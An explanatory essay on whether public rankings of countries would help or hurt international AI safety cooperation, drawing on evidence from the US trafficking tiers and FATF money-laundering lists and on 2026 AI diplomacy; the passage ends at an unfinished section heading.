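# Do public rankings of countries help or hurt international AI safety cooperation?

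## What is a public ranking of countries, and how could it affect cooperation on AI safety?

A public ranking of countries is a published comparison that grades states by position, score, tier or list. Governments, international bodies and private groups produce them on subjects such as corruption, press freedom and money laundering. In *Politics by Number* (2015), the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons cite a count of 178 such measures and note that the vast majority of those in use date from after 1990, although agencies were rating the creditworthiness of states as early as the 1930s.

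Some people now want lists of this kind for artificial intelligence, showing which governments keep the technology safe and which do not. Such lists are cheap to produce and need no treaty, and governments sometimes change their laws to get off them. But AI safety also depends on help that governments have to give willingly, such as early news of an accident or access for foreign testers, and a government may give less of this help after a bad public grade.

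### The forms a grade can take

In the narrow sense, a ranking gives each country its own place in an order, as the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business table did until the Bank ended it in 2021. A tier is a grade that several countries share, with no order among them. The best-known use of tiers is in the US State Department's annual Trafficking in Persons Report (the TIP Report), which places countries in tiers from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

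A list names only some states. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, keeps a "black list" of high-risk states and a "grey list" of states under increased monitoring. A watch list is a published category for states at risk of falling to the lowest tier. The US State Department added one to its Trafficking in Persons (TIP) Report in 2004, between Tier 2 and Tier 3.

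A composite index is a single score made by weighting and adding many indicators. Ease of Doing Business was one, and it ranked countries by their scores on matters such as starting a company and registering property. In a peer review, experts from other states assess a country, and they may or may not publish a grade. When the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, reviews a member's foreign aid, officials from two other members examine the programme and the OECD publishes their findings without a score. Such a review is public but is not a ranking, because it doesn't place countries above or below one another.

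### Four choices in every scheme

Whoever designs a ranking (the ranker) has four decisions to make and can make each separately, though people tend to argue as if the only one were whether to publish.

Whoever designs a ranking must decide who will judge. The State Department alone grades other governments' work on trafficking, while the FATF's members judge one another as well as outsiders. Private groups also act as judges. Greenpeace, for example, has published a blacklist of fishing operations. How much weight a grade carries depends on who gives it. Kelley and Simmons give the example of a "World Competitiveness Index", which a Swiss institute publishes and which would carry a different weight if Russians had written it. Switzerland has little power to coerce other countries, but it has credibility on competitiveness.

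Then there is what to measure. The TIP Report grades a government's efforts against trafficking, which is a different thing from how much trafficking happens there. With a composite index the choice of weights can decide the order. Suppose a ranker scores two countries out of 100 on their AI laws and on how well they enforce them. Country A gets 80 for laws and 40 for enforcement, and country B gets 50 and 60. With equal weights, A wins by 60 to 55:

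- A: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60
- B: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 60 = 55

Put 0.3 on laws and 0.7 on enforcement and B wins, 57 to 52. Neither country has done anything in the meantime.

The result can be published, shared with the other members of a club, or given only to the government concerned, and different parts can go to different readers. Government testers of AI models already face a similar choice. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute summarises the Canadian AI Safety Institute's argument that testers should be as transparent as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but withhold a few things, such as test data on chemical or biological hazards and techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards.

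Finally, rankings differ in their consequences, and some have no official ones. A country on the US watch list for intellectual property violations can face extra reviews outside the yearly cycle. Since 2004, a poor TIP tier has put a country's American aid at risk, but countries have rarely lost aid this way, either because of waivers or because sanctions were already in force. Organizations that did not produce a ranking can also attach consequences to it. When Kelley and Simmons wrote, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, used 17 indicators produced by outside bodies to choose which countries to fund, and it helped only those above the median.

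### How a grade could move a government

A foreign office that grades other countries can influence their governments even before it gives a grade. People behave differently when they know someone is watching, and Kelley and Simmons expect the same of ministries, particularly when the monitoring is regular and covers every country, which makes it harder for a government to complain of being singled out. The grade then adds a comparison that a minister, journalist or banker can understand within seconds, while the full report might take weeks to read.

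They describe three channels through which a ranking can influence a government, one of which is domestic politics. A bad grade gives campaigners, opposition parties and worried businesses grounds to criticize the government, and the prospect of that criticism may be enough to make officials review a policy before the grade comes out. After Honduras received a Tier 2 rating in 2004, the newspaper *El Heraldo* called on the government to do better, partly because American cooperation was at stake and partly because it was "their legal and moral obligation".

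Rankings can also influence policy by embarrassing individual officials. Many rankings grade a policy for which one minister or department is responsible, and those officials may change it before the next round to protect their reputations among their peers. This can work even when the ranker has no money or force behind it, but only if the officials respect the ranker's opinion.

The remaining channel is outside pressure, through markets or other states. A credit rating agency controls few resources of its own, but a downgrade can drive investors away. Kelley and Simmons suggest that money-laundering blacklists may depend on market enforcement, in which banks and investors avoid a listed state, whereas trafficking grades may work more through campaigners at home. One grade can also affect another, since a credit agency may take a country's corruption score into account.

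On their account, a ranking puts strong pressure on states only if the ranker has high standing, the grades compare states with one another, and a clear line separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct. It also helps if the ranker publicizes the result widely. A black list or watch list draws the line most starkly, because a state is either on it or off it.

AI safety in late 2026 meets some of these conditions better than others. Anyone can produce a comparison, but standing is harder to establish because much of the expertise needed to judge the leading AI powers is inside those countries, which are rivals. There is also no clear line yet, because governments have only begun to agree on how to test a model and have not agreed on what a responsible state must do.

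### Compliance and cooperation

Kelley and Simmons's theory is meant to explain compliance, which is whether a state does what the ranker wants. They tested it on whether countries had made human trafficking a crime. Cooperation is a separate outcome, which is whether a state remains willing to share information, admit assessors, agree on standards and negotiate. A ranking can increase one while reducing the other.

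Suppose a group of governments publishes a yearly list of countries that do not require companies to test advanced AI models before release. One listed country passes a testing law and is removed a year later. Its officials have also learned that anything foreigners discover about its laboratories may appear in the next edition. When a company there loses control of a model for a weekend, the ministry has the fault repaired and tells nobody abroad. It also refuses a visit from foreign testers whom it would have admitted two years earlier. The list has improved compliance, but the other governments don't hear about a fault that their own companies' models may share. If the ministry never enforces the law, the result is paper compliance, and the other governments have gained even less.

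Public grading can also open up a subject that governments have neglected or kept private. Before the State Department began its monitoring, according to Kelley and Simmons, most governments did not systematically gather information on trafficking or would not share it. Yearly questions from US embassies then brought foreign ministries, prosecutors, border police and charities into contact with one another. It is doubtful how far this applies to AI, because charities can find trafficking victims and witnesses without a ministry's help, while very few people outside a company may ever know that one of its models misbehaved. A ranker of AI safety would therefore depend more on what the graded party chose to reveal.

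Compliance and cooperation should also be considered separately because a dispute over a rating can mean different things for each. Kelley and Simmons take governments' disputes over their ratings, some of them furious, as a first sign that the ratings have influence. This is reasonable evidence about compliance, since governments wouldn't bother to attack a rating that didn't matter to them. But the same dispute may make a government less willing to help someone who needs its cooperation the next month.

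### AI safety and AI security

AI safety means preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. AI security means protecting models, and the computers that run them, from theft and sabotage. The most important thing to protect is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Poor security can undermine safety, since someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards. Publishing the finding that a country does not test its models for dangerous abilities gives its citizens and neighbours information they can act on, but publishing the finding that its data centres are easy to break into helps attackers.

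Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so English accounts of the same event can differ. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, he called for coordination against the "safety risks" of AI according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and on AI "security risks" according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Anyone ranking countries on "AI safety" would have to specify, in both languages, which meaning they intended.

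### What governments do together in late 2026

International cooperation on AI safety consists of loosely connected meetings, reports and technical exchanges. Almost all of it is voluntary, and it does not depend on a system for grading countries.

The most visible part of international cooperation on AI safety is a series of summits that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Later summits were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The first was called the "AI Safety Summit", the Paris one the "AI Action Summit" and the Indian one, in February 2026, the "AI Impact Summit". The agenda widened as the names changed, but this did not make agreement easier. In Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical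 AI that 60 countries endorsed, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The network of government AI institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name. Ten members founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a matter of long-term priorities. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said that the American institute would continue to advocate "for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for good measurement.

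The members do technical work. At their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, they completed their first guidance on best practice, which AISI describes as advice for outside evaluators on choosing tests, drawing out a model's full abilities and making results comparable. Any future ranking would need comparable results, but this guidance is for comparing AI models, not for grading the countries where companies build them.

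Two other efforts aim to produce a shared account of the evidence. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, leads experts from many countries in reviewing research on the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly approved an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which governments discuss policy. China has sponsored its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It has its headquarters in Shanghai, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026).

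The talks between the United States and China are the most important part of international cooperation on AI safety, because those two countries build the most capable models. These talks are also the newest and most fragile part. An official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* called a "mismatch". More than two years then passed without another official dialogue, as Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

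Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two sides to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent kept export controls on AI chips out of the discussion. Within a week the two presidents had agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. They may not have agreed on what to call the subject. The White House said both leaders had settled on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the official Chinese text, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares with the American one, still says "AI".

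The plans for November were more concrete. In a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the presidents agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua did not mention a session of the new dialogue in its report of the meeting. Trump publicly opposed global AI regulation the same day, EconoTimes reported. Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

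Public statements up to mid-November did not cover who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, a gap that EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. The channel's value will depend on whether officials in Beijing and Washington are willing to use it to report embarrassing accidents.

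## Did the US trafficking tiers change what governments did?

The American trafficking tiers are a good case for studying the effects of a public ranking, because the State Department has graded governments every year since 2001 and one of its main demands, a law against trafficking, is easy to check. There is fairly strong evidence that the grades led governments to pass such laws sooner. The evidence that governments then caught more traffickers is much weaker, and the main statistical study did not measure cooperation.

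### How a country gets its tier

Congress set up the system in the Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000. The act requires the Secretary of State to report each year on what foreign governments do about trafficking, and it lists four minimum standards for judging them. Three concern a country's laws and the penalties in them, according to *Human Trafficking* (2016), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress. The fourth concerns what the government does with those laws and has 12 criteria, such as whether the authorities shelter victims and whether they have made appreciable progress since the year before.

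American embassies collect information from ministries, police and charities. The State Department's trafficking office then drafts an entry on each country and recommends a tier. Other bureaus, which deal with the same governments on other matters, can object, and the Secretary of State makes the final decision. In 2015, senior diplomats overruled the office's experts on Malaysia and Cuba, according to Mother Jones' *State Department Officials Overruled Their Own Human Trafficking Experts* (2015).

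Tier 1 governments fully meet the minimum standards. Tier 2 governments do not but are making "significant efforts" to, and Tier 3 governments do neither. The U.S. Department of State's *2026 Trafficking in Persons Report Assessment Questions* limits what embassies report to official action and excludes the work of charities and international organizations, so a government gets no credit for a shelter that a charity runs alone.

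Tier 2 soon held so many countries that it was hard to tell them apart, so Congress ordered the watch list in 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The State Department’s Trafficking in Persons Report*, a country can be moved there from ordinary Tier 2 if it has a very large or fast-growing number of victims and is not taking proportionate action, or if its government has failed to show that it did more than in the previous year. Of the 1,345 grades that Kelley and Simmons counted up to the early 2010s, about half were Tier 2, 21% were on the watch list, 18% were Tier 1 and 11% were Tier 3.

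Some countries stayed on the watch list year after year, which weakened it as a warning, so Congress added a time limit in 2008. A country that has spent two years in a row on the list must go to Tier 3 in the next report unless the president grants a waiver. To qualify for one, the country's government must have a written plan that would amount to significant efforts, and enough resources to carry it out. The first automatic downgrades came in 2013. A waiver could originally last two years, but in January 2019 Congress cut this to one, so the longest possible stay fell from four years to three. In the 2019 report, Cuba and Saudi Arabia dropped to Tier 3 after four years on the watch list and the Gambia after two, while seven other countries stayed on it with waivers.

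The United States can also restrict some kinds of aid to Tier 3 countries, along with certain other American and multilateral funds, and since 2015 Congress has kept them out of some trade negotiations. Countries have rarely lost aid over a bad tier, so the main penalty for most governments has been embarrassment. This makes the trafficking tiers a closer parallel to a possible AI safety ranking, whose publisher may have no aid to withhold.

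### What happened to countries with bad grades

When the State Department began its reports, fewer than 10% of countries had made trafficking a crime. By about 2012, roughly 70% had. The tiers can't account for all of this increase, because the United Nations adopted a protocol against trafficking in 2000 that obliges its parties to pass such laws, and 157 states had ratified it by the autumn of 2013. The test of the tiers' effect is whether graded countries acted faster than similar countries with no grade or a better one.

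Kelley and Simmons tested this with global data for 2000 to 2011. They counted a law only if it banned both sex and labour trafficking, covered men, women and children, and prescribed minimum sentences of three to five years.

They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers often use to study how long patients survive. For each year, the model compares countries that pass their first trafficking law with those that still have none, and it drops countries once they have legislated. A hazard ratio of 2 means that a group of countries passes laws at twice the rate of the baseline group, other measured factors being equal. Because the model compares countries at the same point in time, a worldwide trend toward trafficking laws would not produce a high ratio by itself.

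The other measured factors included civil liberties, the share of women in parliament, ratification of the UN protocol, the proportion of countries in the region that already had a law, and how much basic information about a country was missing. Kelley and Simmons used values from earlier years for all of these, and for the grades, to reduce the risk of mistaking a consequence of a new law for its cause. Their largest models covered 160 countries, 107 of which passed a law during the period.

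Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to criminalize trafficking in a given year as countries outside it. The middle column below gives the ratio for each grade, compared with the same outside group. The last column illustrates these ratios using a made-up 4% yearly chance that a country outside the report passes a law.

| Position | Hazard ratio | Chance of a law within five years |
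|---|---|---|
| Not in the report | 1 (baseline) | 18% |
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 | 41% to 50% |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 | 29% to 32% |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 | 61% to 63% |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 | 77% to 81% |

The arithmetic goes like this. With a 4% chance each year, the chance of still having no law after five years is 0.96 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.82. That leaves an 18% chance of having passed one. A hazard ratio applies to the underlying rate, so to use it one raises the chance of having no law to the power of the ratio:

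- Outside the report: 1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18%
- Watch list, with a ratio of 4.6: 1 − 0.96^(5 × 4.6) = 1 − 0.96²³ ≈ 61%

Multiplying 4% by 4.6 gives 64% over five years, which is a little too high. The example also keeps a country on the watch list for longer than the rules now allow, so it only illustrates the size of the ratio.

The most useful comparison for anyone designing a ranking is between the watch list and ordinary Tier 2. Watch-listed countries passed laws at about 2.6 to 2.8 times the rate of Tier 2 countries, a figure that comes from dividing the watch list's ratio by Tier 2's. Tier 2's own effect was too small to distinguish from zero in one of the two models, and only just passed a lenient test in the other. Governments seem willing to accept a middling grade. Tier 1 countries passed laws faster than Tier 2 countries, and Kelley and Simmons suggest that Tier 1 countries wanted to keep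 their good grade.

These estimates are imprecise. The paper's standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3 to about 9 for the watch list. We can be fairly confident that watch-listed countries legislated faster than countries outside the report, but much less confident about how much faster.

The timing of new laws supports the idea that the grade itself mattered. Kelley and Simmons looked at the first time a country fell to the watch list or to Tier 3. A year later, its rate of passing a law was about 26% higher, which could easily be chance. The rate was 68% higher after two years and roughly double after three, about as long as drafting a criminal law and getting it through a parliament would be expected to take.

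American aid seems to explain little of this. It had almost no effect on countries outside the report, and countries in the report tended to pass laws faster even if they received no aid. Countries that passed laws did not get more aid afterwards. Aid and scrutiny may have worked better together, but the evidence fell just short of the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

Officials' behaviour also suggests that governments care how the tiers affect their reputation. When the State Department moved Pakistan up from the watch list, the country's Interior Ministry credited its minister in a press release and said the upgrade had "improved the stature of Pakistan before the world".

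### Were these countries about to act anyway?

The State Department did not assign tiers at random. If it tended to give low grades to countries that were already drafting a law, the tiers would seem effective even if they had no effect. Jordan is an example of this problem, because American officials apparently put it on the watch list to speed up a law that had long been stalled. The grade may have helped, but it cannot have started the process.

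Kelley and Simmons looked for a general pattern of this kind and did not find one. Austria and Australia were in Tier 1 until they fully criminalized trafficking, and Chile entered the report in Tier 2 in 2004 and stayed there until it passed its law in 2011. Across all countries, bad grades went more often to governments that were less democratic and more corrupt, with a weaker rule of law. Less free countries were also slower to legislate, so this grading pattern should, if anything, have made the tiers look less effective than they were.

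Some of the evidence points the other way. Countries that had ratified the UN protocol, and so had already promised to pass a law, had about 2.6 times the odds of being placed on the watch list or in Tier 3. Bad grades were also more common where more charities worked on trafficking. The models adjust for ratification, though, and the main results held when Kelley and Simmons left out the first four years of the report. The results also held without European Union members, which had their own obligations to criminalize trafficking, and without countries that stayed in Tier 1 or Tier 3 for the whole period.

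No such check can account for what diplomats know that isn't in the data. For example, an embassy may recommend a downgrade because it has heard that a justice minister wants a law and needs an excuse. Kelley and Simmons acknowledge that their analysis cannot settle cause and effect.

The baseline group is a further weakness. The first report, in 2001, graded only 79 countries, and until 2009 a country needed roughly 100 known cases of trafficking to be included. Later reports covered nearly every country. The countries "outside the report" therefore come mainly from the early years, and many of them had little documented trafficking and presumably less reason to legislate. When Kelley and Simmons added measures of how severe trafficking was, the ratio for being in the report rose to 5.7. This is reassuring, but the model failed a test of its assumptions and they did not rely on it. The gap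 between the watch list and Tier 2 is better evidence, because the State Department was watching both groups.

Harmon, Arnon and Park (2022) concluded in *TIP for Tat*, an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, that political bias influenced the tiers more than changing standards did. The State Department publishes a written account of each country as well as a tier. They used a machine-learning algorithm to study how the accounts translate into tiers, and whether that translation had shifted because standards rose over time or because American interests interfered.

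This makes the earlier result harder to interpret but does not refute it. If the State Department spared friendly governments that would have responded to a bad grade, the true effect of shaming could be larger than the estimate, but if it spared governments that would have ignored one, the estimate is too high. In *Dean Judith Kelley Answers 5 Questions About 2019 Trafficking Persons Report* (Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy, 2019), Kelley accepted that political pressure had occasionally affected the report but thought it kept "great credibility throughout the world". Her book *Scorecard Diplomacy* argues at length that the grades influence governments.

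The watch list probably led a good number of countries to pass trafficking laws sooner. The size of the effect is uncertain, but it was probably smaller than the headline ratios, because those compare graded countries with an unusual group of ungraded ones.

### From laws to prosecutions

Passing a law against trafficking is the easiest of these changes to get from a government. Kelley and Simmons chose it as their outcome because it is relatively objective, and they regard it as necessary but not sufficient. They point out that a law often makes enforcement possible, and they cite research suggesting that strict enforcement makes trafficking routes between countries less likely. But they tested only whether a bad grade leads to a law. The law may not lead to arrests, and arrests may not reduce the number of victims.

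In a 2016 audit, GAO found that the State Department had never systematically assessed whether its trafficking report was effective. GAO said that the report's effect on governments was "not well understood". Department officials told the auditors that the report was useful in their dealings with other countries and that they were working on ways to assess it. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to assess the report's effectiveness.

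The auditors also read the written accounts of 82 countries that had changed tier, and most of the accounts did not explicitly explain the change. A ministry that can't tell what earned it a downgrade will probably do whatever is most visible from Washington, such as passing a law, rather than enforcement work that is harder to see, such as training a rural police force to recognize forced labour.

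A close match between tiers and prosecutions would not show that the tiers caused the prosecutions, because the State Department considers prosecutions when it decides on a tier. In *Empirical Analysis of the US State Department's Annual Trafficking in Persons Report*, Van der Vink, Carlson and colleagues examined how well convictions, prosecutions, identified victims and other factors predicted a country's tier. To show that the tiers improved enforcement, a researcher would have to find that prosecutions rose faster in countries after they received a poor ranking than in similar countries that did not receive one.

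Counting victims is harder still. Trafficking is hidden, victims may fear the police or deportation, and some governments keep no systematic records or ignore whole categories, such as the trafficking of men. In 2019 the State Department estimated that there were 24.9 million victims worldwide, but nobody can use a global estimate to tell whether the number fell in a country such as Honduras after it received a low tier. The number of victims that police identify may rise because a government has started to look for them.

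An AI ranking would run into the same difficulty. A ranker could easily check whether a country has a law requiring companies to test their models, but it would be much harder to see from abroad whether the companies test honestly. If the ranker counted reported accidents, a country with good monitoring would look worse than a country with none, because it would report more of them.

The trafficking tiers suggest that a bad grade need not end a working relationship, but they don't really test whether AI safety cooperation would survive one. The US report has provoked some angry reactions, but many governments criticize it in public and cooperate with American diplomats in private, according to the political science site Good Authority. These governments were cooperating on the subject of the grade with the country that would grade them again the following year, so they could hope for a better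 tier in return. An AI ministry deciding whether to report a hidden accident could not count on that reward.

### The tiers in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 trafficking report appeared nearly three months late, after the State Department laid off most of the staff in the office that prepares it, according to NTV Kenya's *US puts Brazil, South Africa on human trafficking watch list*. It moved Brazil and South Africa to the watch list while both governments were quarrelling with the Trump administration. Laos and Chad fell to Tier 3, while Djibouti and Turkmenistan moved out of it, as The Guardian Nigeria reported in *US downgrades Brazil, South Africa on human trafficking*.

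The State Department released the 2026 report on October 8, more than three months after the June 30 legal deadline. Its announcement, *Release of the 2026 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2026), called for accountability from governments that fail to punish traffickers, but some countries' grades seem inconsistent with that call.

Cabo Verde is the clearest case. It moved up from the watch list to Tier 2 after its authorities began one prosecution, sent one victim for help, trained police and border officers, and updated their procedures for identifying victims. But they had convicted nobody and had reported no efforts against officials complicit in trafficking, according to *Cabo Verde sai da lista de países com tráfico humano "muito significativo"* (2026) by RTP, Portugal's public broadcaster.

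The rules help explain the upgrade. A country can land on the watch list for failing to show more effort than the year before, so beginning a new prosecution can help it get off the list. This may be fair to a small state with few known cases, since police shouldn't be pushed to bring false ones. But it also means that a government can improve its tier by doing very little, provided it did less the previous year.

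Guyana shows the opposite problem. *Guyana Trafficking Probes Halve as US Keeps Tier 1* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the country stayed in Tier 1 although its investigations fell from 31 to 16 and the authorities referred only 25 of 390 victims (about 6%) to care. Investigations can fall for innocent reasons, but so few referrals seem hard to reconcile with a grade for governments that fully meet the standards.

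Other tier changes followed enforcement more closely. Ghana rose to Tier 1, where it is the only African country, as its prosecutions more than tripled, according to Diarra (2026), in *Ghana Rises to Tier 1 in US Trafficking Report*. Djibouti, which was in Tier 3 as recently as 2024, rose to Tier 2. The State Department cited a rise in convictions but warned that victims still lacked care, according to The Rio Times' *Djibouti Rises to Tier 2 in US Trafficking Report* (2026). Both cases are weak evidence that the tiers work, though they are what would be expected if the tiers did. The State Department selected these countries for promotion after their enforcement had improved, and the grades don't show what prompted the improvement.

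Bolivia is in its second year on the watch list and a year away from a downgrade to Tier 3 (The Rio Times, *Bolivia Stays on US Trafficking Watch List on 8 October*, 2026). Barbados is also in its second year, with no prosecutions and no victims identified since 2021 (The Rio Times, *Barbados Stays on Tier 2 Watch List*, 2026). So is Brazil, where the State Department judged action against traffickers inadequate. Under the rules as they stood in 2019, all three would fall to Tier 3 in 2027 unless they improve or the president grants them another year. Their behavior before then will be worth watching, because the deadline is public and each needs to take only a small step to avoid Tier 3.

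Some governments have been in the lowest tier for so long that the grade puts little more pressure on them. Cuba fell to Tier 3 in 2019 and is still there (Nunez, *U.S. Human Trafficking Report Highlights Cuban Recruitment for Mercenary Roles in Ukraine*, 2026). China also remains in Tier 3, partly over forced labour and the detention of ethnic and religious minorities (webindia123, *US State Department report keeps China in Tier 3 over forced labour*, 2026). The high ratio for Tier 3 in Kelley and Simmons's study is an average across many countries, most of them far weaker than the United States, so it is a poor guide to how China would respond to a bad American grade on AI safety.

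## Did the money-laundering lists work, and was it because markets punished listed states?

A bad trafficking tier mostly threatens a government with embarrassment, but being put on one of the FATF's lists is supposed to drive away banks and investors. Scholars, officials and journalists often say this is why almost every country has promised to follow the FATF's standards, which are formally voluntary.

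The lists do seem to have made governments pass laws, but it is less certain that market punishment was the reason. Researchers using a fuller set of data did not find the expected drop in money flowing to listed states. There is also little sign that the new laws have stopped much laundering.

### The first blacklist

The G7 countries created the FATF in 1989 to coordinate action against drug money. For its first decade it relied on written recommendations and peer review among its members, whose policies moved much closer to the common standard. Small countries with large financial sectors had less reason to join in, because they attracted clients partly by offering secrecy. In February 2000 the FATF published criteria for a list of "non-cooperative countries and territories" and a set of possible countermeasures, ranging from warnings to banks to full economic sanctions.

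*Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* (Nershi 2021) describes the listings and how governments responded. The FATF reviewed 29 jurisdictions, put 15 on the list in June 2000 and added eight the next year. Of the original 15, the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama quickly met every demand. Seven others made significant concessions, and three did enough to avoid sanctions. Only Nauru moved too slowly, and the United States and other members imposed full sanctions on it. In the Philippines, the FATF rejected a new anti-laundering bill before the president had signed it, and she sent it back to Congress and asked it to act quickly.

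This looks more like government pressure than market punishment. FATF members told their banks to make extra checks on any transaction involving a listed country, and threatened harsher measures. A bank that then dropped its customers in Dominica may have done so because the checks cost more than those customers brought in. Nershi concludes that the blacklist worked mainly through coercion by powerful states, with banks carrying out their governments' instructions.

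She also tried to measure the damage using the synthetic control method, which compares each blacklisted country with an average of unlisted countries, weighted to resemble it before the listing. Nershi could do this for nine of the 23 blacklisted jurisdictions. In the years after listing, income per person averaged 19% below the comparison figure in the Bahamas, 10% below in Dominica and 4% below in Israel. There was little difference in the other six (Egypt, Guatemala, Hungary, Nigeria, Panama, and St. Vincent and the Grenadines).

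The three losses are hard to attribute to the blacklist. The Bahamas left it within a year, yet its income was still below the predicted level 14 years later. Israel's listing coincided with the second intifada and a worldwide slump in technology shares. Nershi's working hypothesis is that countries with large service sectors suffered more, but services made up almost the same share of the economy in Dominica and St. Vincent, and only Dominica fell behind. With only nine countries, local problems in one or two can create an apparent pattern.

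The blacklist produced compliance quickly, but the FATF had to give it up to get help it needed from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The FATF had reviewed none of its own members, although Switzerland and Luxembourg would have failed, and it demanded that the Bahamas license all its financial institutions when no FATF member did so. In 2002 the FATF wanted the IMF to help with its evaluations. IMF board members from developing countries objected to the blacklist, and the IMF agreed to help only if the FATF ended it. The FATF stopped reviewing new countries that year and removed the last country from the list in 2006.

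### How a country gets listed now

The present system dates from about 2010 and gives a government much more warning. A chart by the FATF sets out the sequence, which begins with an evaluation that every country undergoes about once a decade:

1. Experts from other countries and international bodies review the country's laws, then visit to see how it applies them. They write a draft report and discuss it with the government. The members debate it in the plenary, the FATF's decision-making meeting, before they publish the final version.
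2. If the report finds serious weaknesses, the country has a year to fix them, with outside help, before the FATF considers naming it publicly. This is the observation period.
3. If it makes too little progress, a regional group of officials drafts an action plan in consultation with the government.
4. The government makes a high-level political commitment to finish the plan by agreed dates, and its name goes on the grey list.
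5. It reports regularly to the regional group, which meets three times a year and also offers advice.
6. When it has completed the plan, a team visits to check that the reforms work and will last. The plenary then decides whether to remove it.

The plenary's 40 members make every decision to list or delist by consensus. In the last steps of Algeria's delisting, the FATF judged in February 2026 that the country had substantially completed its plan, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). Algeria left the list in June, after the on-site check.

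This is close to graduated listing, but differs because the evaluation report is public from the start. The observation year delays only the listing itself, when the FATF reduces a long technical report to a place on a list. A government also joins the grey list by agreeing to a plan, so its officials can announce a commitment as well as a failure.

A country that lets its plan lapse can move to the black list. Myanmar committed to its plan in February 2020, and the plan expired in September 2021 with most of the work undone. In October 2022 the FATF called on all countries to apply enhanced due diligence to Myanmar, which means banks should watch business with it more closely. According to Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2025), the FATF would consider countermeasures if it saw no further progress by February 2026. In October 2026 Myanmar still faced only the call for closer checks. Under the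 present lists, the FATF has called for countermeasures, such as closing the local branches of a country's banks, only against Iran and North Korea.

The FATF does not ask for measures this strong against grey-listed countries. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, explains that the FATF does not require enhanced due diligence for these countries, and that banks should not cut off whole classes of customers. If the grey list works because banks pull out, it depends on behaviour that the FATF tells them to avoid.

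The new procedure is fairer than the old one in at least one respect, because the FATF now lists its own members, including Turkey and South Africa. But the consensus rule still favours governments with powerful allies. Nershi cites news accounts that Pakistan lobbied China and Russia to block a listing and received tacit assurances from them and from Malaysia. China and the United States both sit in the plenary, and either seems very unlikely to agree to its own listing. If an AI list also required consensus, the hardest countries to list would be China and the United States, whose laboratories matter most.

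### Morse's case for market enforcement

The best-known defence of the lists is political scientist Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws criminalising terrorist financing. She also found that international banks moved resources away from listed states, and argued that this raised the cost of not complying.

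Morse argues that the list works by giving banks information. An evaluation report may be eight years old by the time a banker consults it, while a list is current. The list shows each bank which countries the experts consider risky and suggests what other banks are likely to do, which matters to a bank that doesn't want to be the last lender in a country. Banks can withdraw without a government ordering them to. She expects this to work when the ranker is credible and the countries it monitors compete for capital.

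The legal finding resembles what Kelley and Simmons found about the trafficking watch list, but it doesn't isolate the effect of publicity. A country joins the grey list when it signs up to an action plan with deadlines, regular meetings and technical help, any of which could speed up a law. Comparing countries before and after listing could also understate the list's effect, because it would miss governments that presumably pass the law during the observation year to stay off the list.

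### A second look at the lending data

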